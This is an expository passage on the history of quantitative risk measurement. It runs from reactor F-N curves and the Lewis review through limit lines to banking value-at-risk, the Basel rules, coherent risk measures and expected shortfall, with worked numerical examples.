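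The study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and the most likely result of a melt at less than one death. For a single reactor, the yearly chance of an accident that killed 10 or more people was 1 in 3 million. For 100 or more it was 1 in 10 million, and for 1,000 or more 1 in 100 million. The executive summary compared 100 reactors with other dangers in the United States:

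| Cause | Yearly chance of 100 or more deaths | Yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft crash | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Fire | 1 in 7 | 1 in 200 |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |

The comparison with meteorites understated the risk from reactors, because the curves counted only deaths soon after an accident. For an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor-year, the study's figures imply fewer than 10 early deaths, but they also include about 170 extra cancers a year. Most of these cancers would occur over a few decades, and the total would be in the thousands. The team explained in a footnote that it had left out delayed deaths because it had no comparable data for the other dangers.

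According to notes under the charts, the reactor curves were uncertain by a factor of five either way in probability and a factor of four either way in deaths.

### The Lewis review

In 1977 the Commission asked seven experts, chaired by H. W. Lewis, to review the study. They reported in September 1978 that they could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated", but could not say by how much.

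One reason was a shortage of data. Another was the study's treatment of common cause failures, in which a single event disables several parts at once. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and each fails once in 1,000 times that operators need it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times. If one failure in ten comes from something that stops both, such as a fire in shared cables, they fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often. A fault tree multiplies many such small numbers, so overlooking a shared cause can change the answer far more than an error in any one failure rate.

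Other flaws pushed the estimates up. The study assumed no benefit from operators improvising during an accident, and it often used the cautious assumptions that regulators prefer. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that these flaws mattered more than those that lowered the estimates, and that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. But it agreed with the review that the study understated its uncertainty, and estimated that the error bars were 13 times too narrow.

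The reviewers also criticised the executive summary, by far the most widely read part, for saying too little about the uncertainties and the full consequences of an accident. The Commission withdrew its support for the summary and, in a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International, said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

The review called event trees and fault trees sound methods, but criticized the Commission for paying too little attention to the study's findings on the relative importance of different accidents. The study had found that small leaks, human errors and routine disturbances that force a reactor to shut down mattered a good deal. Six months after the review, the Three Mile Island accident began with such a disturbance. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored the study's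 reputation because the study had identified the weaknesses behind it. This is good evidence for the study's ranking of accidents, but one accident cannot confirm a probability of 1 in 20,000.

In 1978, a Canadian working group proposed a blunter way to handle the uncertainty. Under its proposed rules, which Griesmeyer and Okrent describe, a designer could not claim that a safety system would be unavailable less than once in 1,000 times, even if the calculated figure was lower.

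### Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the curves a general theory. They defined risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario that could go wrong, its probability and the damage it would cause. A running total of the probabilities, starting from the most damaging scenario, gives the exceedance curve. AI researchers have since adopted the definition, including Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

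Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap and reduces a set of scenarios to the mean. They wrote that a single number is "not a big enough concept", and that a single curve isn't either. People who see a risk curve ask how confident the analyst is in it, and Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that the Lewis group's main criticism of the reactor study had been about this confidence.

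Their solution was to separate frequency from probability. If the same plant ran for millions of years, counting the accidents of each size would give one definite curve of frequencies. Nobody has run that experiment, so the analyst draws several possible curves and attaches a probability to each, to express how much is known about the plant.

Suppose analysts consider three versions of the facts about a chemical plant and give the low version a probability of 50%, the middle 40% and the high 10%. The entries are yearly frequencies.

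| Deaths | Low version (50%) | Middle version (40%) | High version (10%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 220 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,200 |

Each column is one F-N curve. The values down a column show outcome variability, and the values across a row show parameter uncertainty. For 100 or more deaths, the frequency could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

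The middle version is also the 90% curve, because the low and middle versions together have a probability of 90%. The analysts can therefore be 90% confident that accidents killing 100 or more people happen no more than once in 50,000 years. Their best single estimate is the weighted average, once in 9,200 years, which is more than five times the frequency on the 90% curve. Almost all of that average comes from the high version, which the 90% curve excludes. A chart with only a median and a 90% curve can therefore leave out most of the risk of the largest accidents. An analyst who wrongly dismissed the high version would cut the average to less than a tenth of its correct value.

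Kaplan and Garrick also answered critics who worried about accidents nobody had thought of. They proposed adding a category called "other" and estimating its frequency from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This evidence is weak when the record is short. By 1978 large commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years. If unforeseen accidents had a frequency of 1 in 100 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only 5%, so the record is strong evidence against a rate that high. The chance would be 74% at 1 in 1,000 and 99% at 1 in 20,000, so the record hardly helps to distinguish between those two rates. Analysts therefore still rely largely on judgment to estimate the frequency of the "other" category for the rare accidents that dominate a curve's tail.

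### Limit lines and the choice of slope

Regulators who want to judge a plant by its F-N curve draw a limit line on the same chart. The usual form, given in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, is

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

Here C is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α sets how fast the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. Taking logarithms gives log F = log C − α log N, a straight line with slope −α on a log-log chart.

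For chemical plants and similar installations, the Dutch line has C = 0.001 and α = 2. The table compares it with a line that starts at the same point but has a slope of −1, and with the 1975 estimates for one American reactor.

| Deaths | Dutch line, slope −2 | Same start, slope −1 | One reactor, 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
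| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |

On the slope −1 line, a tenfold rise in deaths requires a tenfold fall in frequency, so frequency times deaths is the same at every point. TU Delft calls this risk neutral. The Dutch line requires accidents that kill ten times as many people to be a hundred times rarer, so it treats one accident with 100 deaths as seriously as 10,000 accidents with one death each. It is steeper because the public may react more strongly to an explosion that kills 1,000 people than to 1,000 separate deaths on the roads.

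The reactor is far below the slope −1 line everywhere. Against the Dutch line, which was not drawn for reactors, its accident frequency is well below the limit at 10 deaths, exactly at the limit at 100 and ten times the limit at 1,000. Whether the reactor passes therefore depends on the choice of slope. At 100 deaths, the study's uncertainty factor of five could put the reactor on either side of the Dutch line.

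The slope also affects the average number of deaths, because α plays the same role as the tail index of a power law. A plant exactly on the slope −1 line would kill an average of 0.0075 people a year if its largest possible accident killed 1,000, and 0.0098 if it killed 10,000. A plant on the Dutch line would kill an average of less than 0.0017 people a year, however large its accidents could be.

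British proposals relied more on the risk to each person. In 1975 Bowen suggested that no single facility should add more than 1 in 100,000 to anyone's yearly chance of death, although he later thought 1 in 10,000 might be more practical for people living beside a large chemical plant. Griesmeyer and Okrent report that Bowen opposed a stricter frequency limit for disasters because operators would struggle to show that they met it. After a disaster, he argued, it would be hard to tell whether the operator had been unlucky or the analysis had been wrong. He preferred to keep the ordinary limit and require operators to show with high confidence that they met it. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the regulator would compare the limit with an upper curve of the family, such as the 99% curve, instead of making the limit steeper.

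### Evans and Verlander's objection

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argued that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) explains the reasoning. Whether a plant passes depends on a single number, the largest ratio of the plant's frequency to the permitted frequency anywhere on the chart. The plant passes if this ratio is 1 or less, and the rest of its curve has no effect.

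A plant that fails a limit line can kill fewer people on average than one that passes. The line F = 1/N is much too lenient for a real plant, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. A plant whose curve follows this line exactly from 1 to 100 deaths passes, and it kills an average of 5.2 people a year. If a plant's only possible accident kills 100 people and has a frequency of 0.011 a year, the plant fails, with an average of 1.1 deaths a year.

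The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines two systems. In Evans and Høj's example, the first has 0.1 accidents a year with 10 deaths each, and the second has 0.01 accidents a year with 100 deaths each. Both are exactly at the limit:

0.1 / (1/10) = 1 and 0.01 / (1/100) = 1

The two systems together should have twice the allowance of one, or 2/N. Combined, they have accidents with 10 or more deaths at a frequency of 0.11 against a limit of 0.2, and accidents with 100 or more at a frequency of 0.01 against a limit of 0.02. The larger ratio of frequency to limit is 55%, so two systems that have each used their whole allowance are counted as one system that has used only 55% of it. An owner who presented them as a single project could make every accident 80% more frequent and still pass.

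Keeping the limit at 1/N for the combined site causes the opposite problem. The frequency of 0.11 exceeds the limit of 0.1, so the owner can pass by declaring two sites instead of one. In both cases the result depends on how someone groups the hazards, even though the danger to the public is the same. Probable maximum losses have a similar defect, because the figures for two regions do not add up to the figure for the regions combined.

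Evans and Verlander would choose the option with the lowest expected disutility, meaning the average harm, with extra weight on large accidents if society wants it. Averages add up, so in the example, where each system kills an average of one person a year, the pair kills an average of two. But somebody has to choose the weights, and Kaplan and Garrick had already warned that reducing a curve to one number loses much of its information. They preferred to show decision-makers the curves for two designs side by side, along with the difference in cost. They doubted that any level of risk could be acceptable in isolation, because even a small risk is unacceptable if someone can remove it cheaply.

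The objection is strongest where the line alone determines whether a plant is acceptable. In the Netherlands, according to TU Delft, the authorities must justify a plant whether it exceeds the line or stays below it. The line is therefore a screening tool that shows which plants need a closer look and at what size of accident, and an inconsistent result near the line leads to some extra work rather than a wrong decision.

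Estimates also don't need to be as accurate when they are used for screening. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* notes that different consequence models can give different levels of risk for the same plant. The Netherlands responded by standardising the calculation, on the view that it matters more for results to be comparable than correct in absolute terms. If every plant's estimate is wrong by the same factor, the plants are still ranked correctly. This argument works for similar chemical plants, but it is much weaker for a new technology, because its estimate may be wrong by a different factor from the others on the chart.

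### Criteria in recent use

TU Delft describes the 0.001/N² line as the current Dutch reference for individual installations. It applies alongside a limit of 1 in a million a year on individual risk at homes and schools. Since 2017, the Netherlands has used a risk assessment to set a tolerable probability of failure for its main flood defences.

Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numerical limits. Operators must show that they have made risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The consultancy Risktec explains that, in the general scheme, a risk above an upper limit is intolerable and a risk below a lower limit needs no further reduction. Between the two limits, an operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

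American and French nuclear regulators set limits on the frequency of reactor accidents instead of deaths. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give the American thresholds as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. The French threshold for reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one for core damage. WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 for a core melt would meet the American threshold but not the French one. A limit on core damage is easier to check than an F-N curve because the analyst doesn't have to model the wind, the evacuation or the effects of radiation. But it doesn't account for how many people an accident would kill, so a reactor near a city and one in a desert can have the same result.

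## Banking from 1989 to 2002: value-at-risk and the case for expected shortfall

A bank's trading desk can check its risk figures far sooner than a reactor's owner can, because it has a new profit or loss to compare with them every working day. Large American banks began to calculate value-at-risk in the 1980s, when they were taking on more derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share or a currency. Two derivatives with the same face value can carry very different risks, so a bank could no longer learn much about its possible losses by adding up face values.

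### J.P. Morgan's daily figure

Around 1989, managers at J.P. Morgan began to ask for a single daily figure for the whole bank's trading risk. *Risk Management* (1999), a guide by RiskMetrics Group, which later took over this work, describes how the bank took a snapshot of its worldwide positions every afternoon and estimated the loss it should exceed on only one day in twenty, which is a one-day 95% VaR. Dennis Weatherstone, the chief executive in the early 1990s, reputedly said that he paid his risk managers well to look after the other 5%.

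RiskMetrics Group defended this fairly low level. Losses exceed a 95% VaR about once a month, so traders learn what the figure means and notice when it is wrong. Losses exceed a 99.9% VaR only about once in four years, so the group expected traders to take it less seriously and statisticians to have trouble verifying it.

In October 1994 J.P. Morgan published its method under the name RiskMetrics and gave away the data that other firms needed to use it. According to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics*, it released a fifty-page technical document and statistics for about twenty markets. WatersTechnology's *Morgan' Riskmetrics Crunches Numbers On Suns ... For Now* reported that the daily download contained 328 volatilities, which are standard deviations of price changes, and 53,628 correlations, one for each pair of prices. Banks had no common standard at the time, and RiskMetrics soon became one.

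### Three ways to calculate VaR

Banks used three main methods to estimate what their current positions could lose over the next day or few days. The methods differed in where they got the price changes used in the estimate.

The normal approximation, which RiskMetrics used, needs only volatilities and correlations. If the daily results of two positions have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the standard deviation of the total is

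s = √(s₁² + s₂² + 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

If the results also follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean near zero, the 95% VaR is 1.65s and the 99% VaR is 2.33s. Suppose the daily results on a bank's shares have a standard deviation of $1 million, those on its bonds have one of $0.5 million, and the correlation between them is 0.2. Then s for the two together is $1.2 million and the 99% VaR is $2.8 million. If the correlation rose to 1, the 99% VaR would be $3.5 million.

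A normal distribution has a thin tail, so its 99% ES is only 15% larger than its 99% VaR, and a one-day loss of seven standard deviations should happen about once in three billion years. The simplest version of the method also assumes that losses grow in proportion to price changes. This is wrong for options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. Option sellers can lose much more on a large price move than this assumption implies.

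Historical simulation does not assume a formula for the distribution of losses. The bank applies the price changes of each past day to its present positions and ranks the results. With 250 days of data, the 99% VaR is the third-largest loss. Only two days have larger losses, and the method assigns zero probability to any loss worse than the largest in the sample. After a quiet year the VaR is low, and a crash drops out of the calculation once it is older than the period the bank uses.

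Monte Carlo simulation resembles Clark's hurricane program. A computer draws thousands of random price changes from distributions that the modeller has chosen and revalues every position for each draw. The method can handle options and heavy tails, but how heavy the tails are depends on the distributions the modeller chooses.

RiskMetrics Group warned that all three methods assume the future will resemble the past, and that a sudden change in how markets behave can make any of them unreliable. It recommended adding stress tests, in which a bank calculates its loss in a chosen scenario without assigning the scenario a probability.

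### The 1996 Basel amendment

In January 1996 the Basel (then usually spelt Basle) Committee, a group of bank supervisors from twelve countries, allowed banks to use their own VaR models to set the capital they must hold against trading losses. Capital here means mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) gives the rule:

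capital = the larger of yesterday's VaR and k × the average VaR of the last 60 business days, with k at least 3

Banks had to calculate VaR at the 99% level over ten trading days, using at least one year of data. The amendment, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), let them choose among the three methods. They could also calculate a one-day VaR and multiply it by the square root of ten, about 3.2, which is correct if daily results are independent and equally variable. American banks with large trading businesses had to comply from January 1998 under *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), published in the Federal Register.

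A year has about 25 ten-day trading periods, so losses should exceed a 99% ten-day VaR about once every four years. This standard is mild compared with the 200-year loss in European insurance rules, so the multiplier k provided much of the protection. Many commenters on the American proposal thought three was too high and asked for a minimum of one. The Basle Committee replied that price changes often have fatter tails than the models assume, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that a bank needs to survive a long run of losses as well as one bad fortnight. Hendricks and Hirtle noted in *Market Risk Capital* that scaling a ten-day VaR to a full year by the square root of time would require a factor of five, but that comparisons with banks' actual trading results suggested three was enough.

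A short calculation also gives a multiplier close to three. Suppose a supervisor knows only the standard deviation of a bank's results and that gains and losses are symmetric around zero. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the chance of a loss larger than m standard deviations to 1/(2m²), which equals 1% when m is 7.07. The normal approximation puts the 99% VaR at 2.33 standard deviations, so the true VaR could be up to 3.04 times as large. A multiplier of three covers nearly all of that error if the standard deviation is right.

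The Committee also required a backtest. Each quarter, the bank counts the days in the past 250 on which it lost more than its one-day 99% VaR. An accurate model should produce two or three of these exceptions. The Basle Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996) puts a model with up to four exceptions in a green zone, with no penalty. A model with five to nine falls in a yellow zone, where supervisors would generally raise the multiplier, and a model with ten or more falls in a red zone, where they would presume the model was wrong.

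Even with 250 results a year, the test makes many mistakes. An accurate model has an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions. A model whose VaR covers only 97% of days has a 13% chance of staying in the green zone, although its VaR is about a fifth too low if results are normally distributed. The count also ignores the size of losses, so a loss of ten times VaR counts the same as a loss slightly above VaR. Some commenters on the American version asked supervisors to consider the severity of exceptions as well.

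### Taleb, Jorion and Long-Term Capital Management

The options trader Nassim Taleb called VaR "charlatanism" in an interview with the magazine Derivatives Strategy, *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996). He objected that it puts a precise figure on the risk of rare events, which he thought nobody could estimate. Philippe Jorion, a finance professor at the University of California at Irvine, defended VaR in the same magazine, and Taleb replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997).

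Jorion had already pointed out in *Risk2* (1996) that VaR figures have sampling errors, and had still called VaR indispensable. These errors can be modest for ordinary days. If daily results are normally distributed, a year of data gives the 99% VaR to within about 9%, 19 times out of 20. Reading the same quantile off the ranked results, without the normal formula, gives it to within about 20%.

Jorion's best argument was that to calculate VaR, a bank has to collect all its positions in one place, value them at current prices and set up a risk department that does not answer to the traders. He thought this work might be as useful as the number itself. He also argued that VaR would have exposed the bets on interest rates that bankrupted Orange County, California, in 1994. Taleb replied that the county had borrowed too much, and that basic arithmetic would have shown it.

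Taleb's best argument was that the assumptions fail for the losses that matter most. He reported repeated market moves of 7 to 30 standard deviations, as estimated beforehand. A statistician who saw such moves would reject the model rather than conclude that something almost impossible had happened. Taleb also objected to making the model's tails fatter after each crash, because traders adapt and the next crash takes a different form.

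He added that traders have a reason to look for risks that the model misses, because they share in the gains but not the losses. Taleb described a trader who makes a dollar nearly every day and once in a while loses $1,000. If the large loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day, the trader makes no money on average, but the 99% VaR shows no loss. The trader has a 78% chance of getting through a year's backtest without an exception, and almost no chance of reaching the yellow zone. The 99% ES would be $99 and so would reflect the large loss, but the bank can calculate it only if it knows the chance of that loss.

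Taleb wanted risk managers to list what the bank would lose at particular prices, without attaching probabilities, and he wanted the bank to borrow less. He compared VaR to a faulty altimeter, which is worse than none because a pilot without one looks out of the window. The comparison holds only if VaR leads banks to take larger positions or stop looking at the details. Taleb had seen both happen, but he offered anecdotes rather than data.

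Taleb and Jorion were largely arguing about different losses. Taleb conceded that VaR might measure the risks of common events, and Jorion did not claim that it described the worst case. A bank can find out within a year or two whether its VaR for one-day losses at the 95% level is roughly right, which supports Jorion. It has no such check for the losses that could ruin it, and the Basel rule used VaR to set capital against those losses.

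In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) came close to collapse. The fund typically bought one bond and sold a similar but more expensive one, expecting the prices to converge, and it borrowed about $25 for every dollar of its own. According to Rahl, in *Value-at-Risk*, a critical account by a fund manager, VaR was integral to how LTCM built its portfolio.

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt. Investors around the world sold riskier bonds, and bets that LTCM had treated as nearly independent lost money at the same time. The fund lost about $1.7 billion that month. Jorion later calculated that this was more than eight times the monthly standard deviation the fund had expected. In September, 14 banks and brokers put $3.6 billion into the fund at the urging of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

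The losses supported Taleb's arguments that normal distributions understate the chance of extreme losses and that correlations are unstable. They also exposed two dangers that none of the three methods measured. LTCM's positions were so large that selling them pushed prices further against it, and other firms held similar positions.

Some commentators went further and blamed VaR for spreading the 1998 crisis. When prices swing more widely, VaR rises, and a bank with a fixed amount of capital has to sell assets. If many banks sell together, prices fall further and VaR rises again. Taleb had predicted something similar in 1996. Jorion answered in *VAR “not to blame” for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002) that there was no evidence that VaR-based risk systems destabilise the financial system.

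The capital formula partly explains this answer. If a bank's VaR doubles overnight, the 60-day average rises by only about 2% the next day, and the previous day's VaR determines the requirement only if it is more than three times the average. Jorion argued that capital requirements should therefore be smooth over time. But the amendment also required banks to link their traders' limits to the VaR model, and a limit on daily VaR can force immediate sales even when the capital requirement is smooth.

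### Four axioms for a measure of risk

Another objection to VaR applies even if a bank knows every probability exactly. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure should have if supervisors are to base capital requirements on it, and calls a measure with all four "coherent". In the table, L is a loss, with gains counted as negative losses, and ρ(L) is the capital that the measure requires for it.

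| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A position that never loses more than another needs no more capital. | If L₁ ≤ L₂ in every outcome, ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂) |
| Translation invariance | A certain extra loss of c adds c to the capital. | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling a position doubles the capital. | ρ(aL) = aρ(L), for a > 0 |
| Subadditivity | Two positions together need no more capital than the two separately. | ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂) |

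Subadditivity matters to supervisors because without it a bank could reduce its capital requirement by splitting into two companies, just as an owner could pass an F-N limit line by declaring two sites instead of one. It also helps managers inside the bank, because if two desks each keep to a limit of $10 million, the head office knows that their combined risk is at most $20 million.

VaR has the first three properties but not always the fourth. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise no loss. A single loan loses nothing with probability 96%, which is more than 95%, so its 95% VaR is 0. For the pair, the probabilities are:

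- no loss: 0.96² = 92.16%
- a loss of 100: 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.68%
- a loss of 200: 0.04² = 0.16%

The chance of no loss is now below 95%, so the pair has a VaR of 100, even though each loan on its own has a VaR of zero.

For one loan, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% with no loss, so its ES is 80. For the pair they are the 0.16% with a loss of 200 and 4.84% with a loss of 100:

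ES = (0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2

This is well below 80 + 80 = 160, as one would expect from two loans that rarely fail together.

Whether VaR fails depends on the confidence level. At 99%, the VaR is 100 for each loan and also 100 for the pair, so diversification appears to help. VaR fails when each loan's chance of default is slightly smaller than the tail probability that VaR ignores. If a bank has to hold capital for a 99% VaR, a loan with a 0.9% chance of default would, on its own, require none.

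Users of RiskMetrics would not have met this problem under its assumptions. In the normal approximation, VaR is subadditive because the standard deviation of a total is never more than the sum of the separate standard deviations. Subadditivity fails for lumpy or very lopsided losses, such as those from loan defaults and catastrophe insurance. For example, the insurer with branches in Florida and Texas had a 50-year PML larger than the sum of its branches' PMLs.

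### Expected shortfall when losses come in jumps

The loan example also shows why the exact definition of ES matters. The looser version is the average of all outcomes at or above VaR. One loan has a VaR of 0, so this average includes every outcome and equals the mean loss, 4. The pair has a VaR of 100, so the average includes only losses of 100 or more and equals 8 / 0.0784 = 102. That is more than 4 + 4, so the looser version is not subadditive either.

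In symbols, with v for VaR(q), Acerbi and Tasche's definition, which subtracts the surplus, is

ES(q) = [E(L; L ≥ v) − v × (P(L ≥ v) − (1 − q))] / (1 − q)

Here E(L; L ≥ v) multiplies each loss of at least v by its probability and adds the results. For the pair of loans, v is 100 and the sum is 8. Losses of at least 100 have a probability of 7.84%, which is 2.84 percentage points more than the 5% tail. The formula gives (8 − 100 × 0.0284) / 0.05 = 103.2.

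Acerbi and Tasche proved that ES defined in this way is coherent for every distribution with a finite mean. It is subadditive because the pair's ES is the sum of the two loans' average losses in the pair's worst 5% of outcomes, and neither loan's average loss in those outcomes can exceed its average loss in its own worst 5%. The pair's ES therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two separate ES figures.

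Artzner and colleagues had also shown that, when there are finitely many possible outcomes, every coherent measure is the highest expected loss across some set of probability distributions. For 95% ES, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as it was originally. For example, raising one loan's chance of default from 4% to 80% gives an expected loss of 80, which is the loan's ES. ES can therefore be read as a stress test of the probabilities assigned to bad outcomes.

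### Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula

Measuring ES by ranking outcomes is easy when the portfolio is fixed. It is harder when a planner wants to choose the portfolio with the lowest ES, because each change can alter which outcomes are the worst. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way around this. Conditional value-at-risk is their name for ES, and their formula is

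ES(q) = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − q) }

One way to read it is to suppose that a bank sets aside an amount c in advance and pays a penalty on any loss beyond it. At 95%, the penalty is 1/0.05 = 20 for each unit of loss not covered. Setting aside one more unit costs 1 and saves 20 times the chance that the loss exceeds c. This is worth doing as long as that chance is above 5%, so the best c is the VaR, and the total cost at that point is the ES. For the pair of loans:

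| Amount set aside, c | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 × 8 = 160 | 160 |
| 50 | 20 × 4.08 = 81.6 | 131.6 |
| 100 | 20 × 0.16 = 3.2 | 103.2 |
| 200 | 0 | 200 |

The planner can search for the best portfolio and the best c at the same time, without knowing the VaR beforehand. With N equally likely simulated scenarios, the task is to minimise

c + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / ((1 − q) × N)

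where each uᵢ must be at least zero and at least Lᵢ − c, the uncovered loss in scenario i. If the losses are proportional to the amounts invested, and the planner's other constraints are linear too, this is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software can solve with thousands of scenarios. Any solution the software finds is the best one overall. VaR offers no such guarantee, because it can rise and fall several times as the portfolio changes, and a search can stop at a low point that is not the lowest.

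Minimising VaR can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose the bank has 200 to lend and can divide it between the two borrowers in any proportion. The expected loss is 8 however it divides the money.

| Share lent to the first borrower | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 103.2 |
| 75% | 50 | 131.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 160 |

A planner who minimises VaR lends everything to one borrower and has a 4% chance of losing all 200, while one who minimises ES splits the money equally and has a 0.16% chance of losing it all. This advantage depends on having the right scenarios, because optimisation favours positions that look safe in the simulated tail, including those that look safe only because the modeller left out the event that would cause losses on them.

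### Is subadditivity always desirable?

Critics of the fourth axiom point out that combining two businesses can create danger. Suppose a sound insurer merges with one that sells a lot of earthquake cover. When they were separate companies with limited liability, an earthquake could ruin the second and leave the first unharmed. After the merger, an earthquake could ruin the combined company, so the sound insurer's customers have lost the protection of its being separate.

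The reply is that the merger moves the loss between people without increasing the total that goes unpaid. Let K₁ and K₂ be the capital of the two companies. Then in every outcome

max(L₁ + L₂ − K₁ − K₂, 0) ≤ max(L₁ − K₁, 0) + max(L₂ − K₂, 0)

because spare capital in one company can now pay the other's claims. The earthquake customers gain at least as much as the others lose. This is a good answer for a supervisor who cares about total unpaid claims, but it assumes that the merged company keeps all the capital. A subadditive rule may allow it to hold less, and if the reduction is too large, unpaid claims can rise. The answer is also weaker for a supervisor who wants some companies to survive any disaster.

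LTCM's trouble in selling its positions suggests another objection. Applied to two copies of the same position, subadditivity means that doubling it can at most double the required capital. Doubling a position that is already too large to sell quickly may more than double the loss. In 2002 Föllmer and Schied, and separately Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, proposed replacing positive homogeneity and subadditivity with a weaker condition, convexity. It requires that a mixture of two portfolios need no more capital than the same mixture of their separate requirements:

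ρ(aL₁ + (1 − a)L₂) ≤ aρ(L₁) + (1 − a)ρ(L₂), for a between 0 and 1

Such a measure still rewards diversification, but it can assign more than twice the risk to a doubled position. Defenders of the original axioms could answer that the loss model is at fault. If selling a doubled position pushes down the price, its loss is more than 2L, and entering that larger loss in the model raises ES without changing any axiom. The same reasoning applies to mergers that make disasters more likely or more costly, since the merged company's loss is then not L₁ + L₂.

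That defence fails for losses so heavy-tailed that their mean is infinite. For example, the sum of two independent losses from a Lévy distribution, which has a tail index of 0.5, has the same distribution as four times a single loss. The VaR of the pair is therefore twice the sum of the separate VaRs at every level. Pooling makes large losses more likely in this case, and VaR correctly reflects this, while ES is infinite for each loss and for the pair. A planner can take an infinite ES as a warning that no amount of capital is enough, but cannot use it to choose between two portfolios that both have infinite ES.

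## Regulation from 2007 to 2026: choosing a tail measure and testing it

### Trading losses in the financial crisis

Until 2007, VaR looked like a cautious measure of everyday trading losses. From 1999 to 2006, the Swiss bank UBS had no exceptions (days when a bank loses more than its one-day VaR). An accurate 99% VaR would have produced about 20. If trading days are independent, the chance of none is about 2 in a billion, so UBS's VaR was far too high for the markets of the time.

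In the summer of 2007, securities backed by American mortgages lost value and became hard to sell. According to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a Risk.net article from later that year, UBS reported 16 exceptions and Credit Suisse seven. Among American banks, most of which calculated VaR at the 95% level, Bear Stearns reported ten, Goldman Sachs five and Lehman Brothers three. UBS's annual report for 2008 gives 29 exceptions for all of 2007 and 50 for 2008, or one trading day in five. According to the consultancy McKinsey, many banks had more than 30 exceptions in 2007–08, when three to five would have been normal.

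The exception counts were a poor guide to which banks were in danger. An accurate 95% VaR produces about three exceptions a quarter, so Lehman's three were normal, yet it was bankrupt a year later. UBS survived with help from the Swiss state. Another Risk.net article, *Exceptions to the rule*, concluded that exceptions cannot predict bank failures. This is unsurprising because one-day VaR does not measure whether a bank's lenders will stop funding it, as Lehman's did.

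### The measure and its inputs

A VaR figure can be wrong because a quantile is the wrong thing to report, or because the bank estimated the quantile badly. Most of the exceptions in 2007 and 2008 came from bad estimates. UBS explained in its annual report that its model used five years of prices and so responded slowly when markets became more volatile.

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, tested this more directly. They used the daily trading revenues of several large banks to calculate what VaR would have been under other methods. One was GARCH, a model that raises its estimate of volatility after large gains or losses and lowers it after quiet days. The banks' own VaRs were too high before the crisis. During the crisis, losses exceeded them far too often and in clusters. Losses exceeded the GARCH VaRs less often and without clustering.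 Both sets of figures were VaRs, so the difference came from the inputs. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that the banks' figures became too high again after the crisis.

Some positions hardly entered the VaR calculation. Jorion's paper on the lessons of the crisis cites a $19 billion loss at UBS on mortgage-backed securities in 2007. The bank told its shareholders in 2008 that it had treated many of its top-rated mortgage securities as fully hedged, so they added nothing to VaR. Expected shortfall (ES), calculated from the same positions and five years of prices, would have left them out too.

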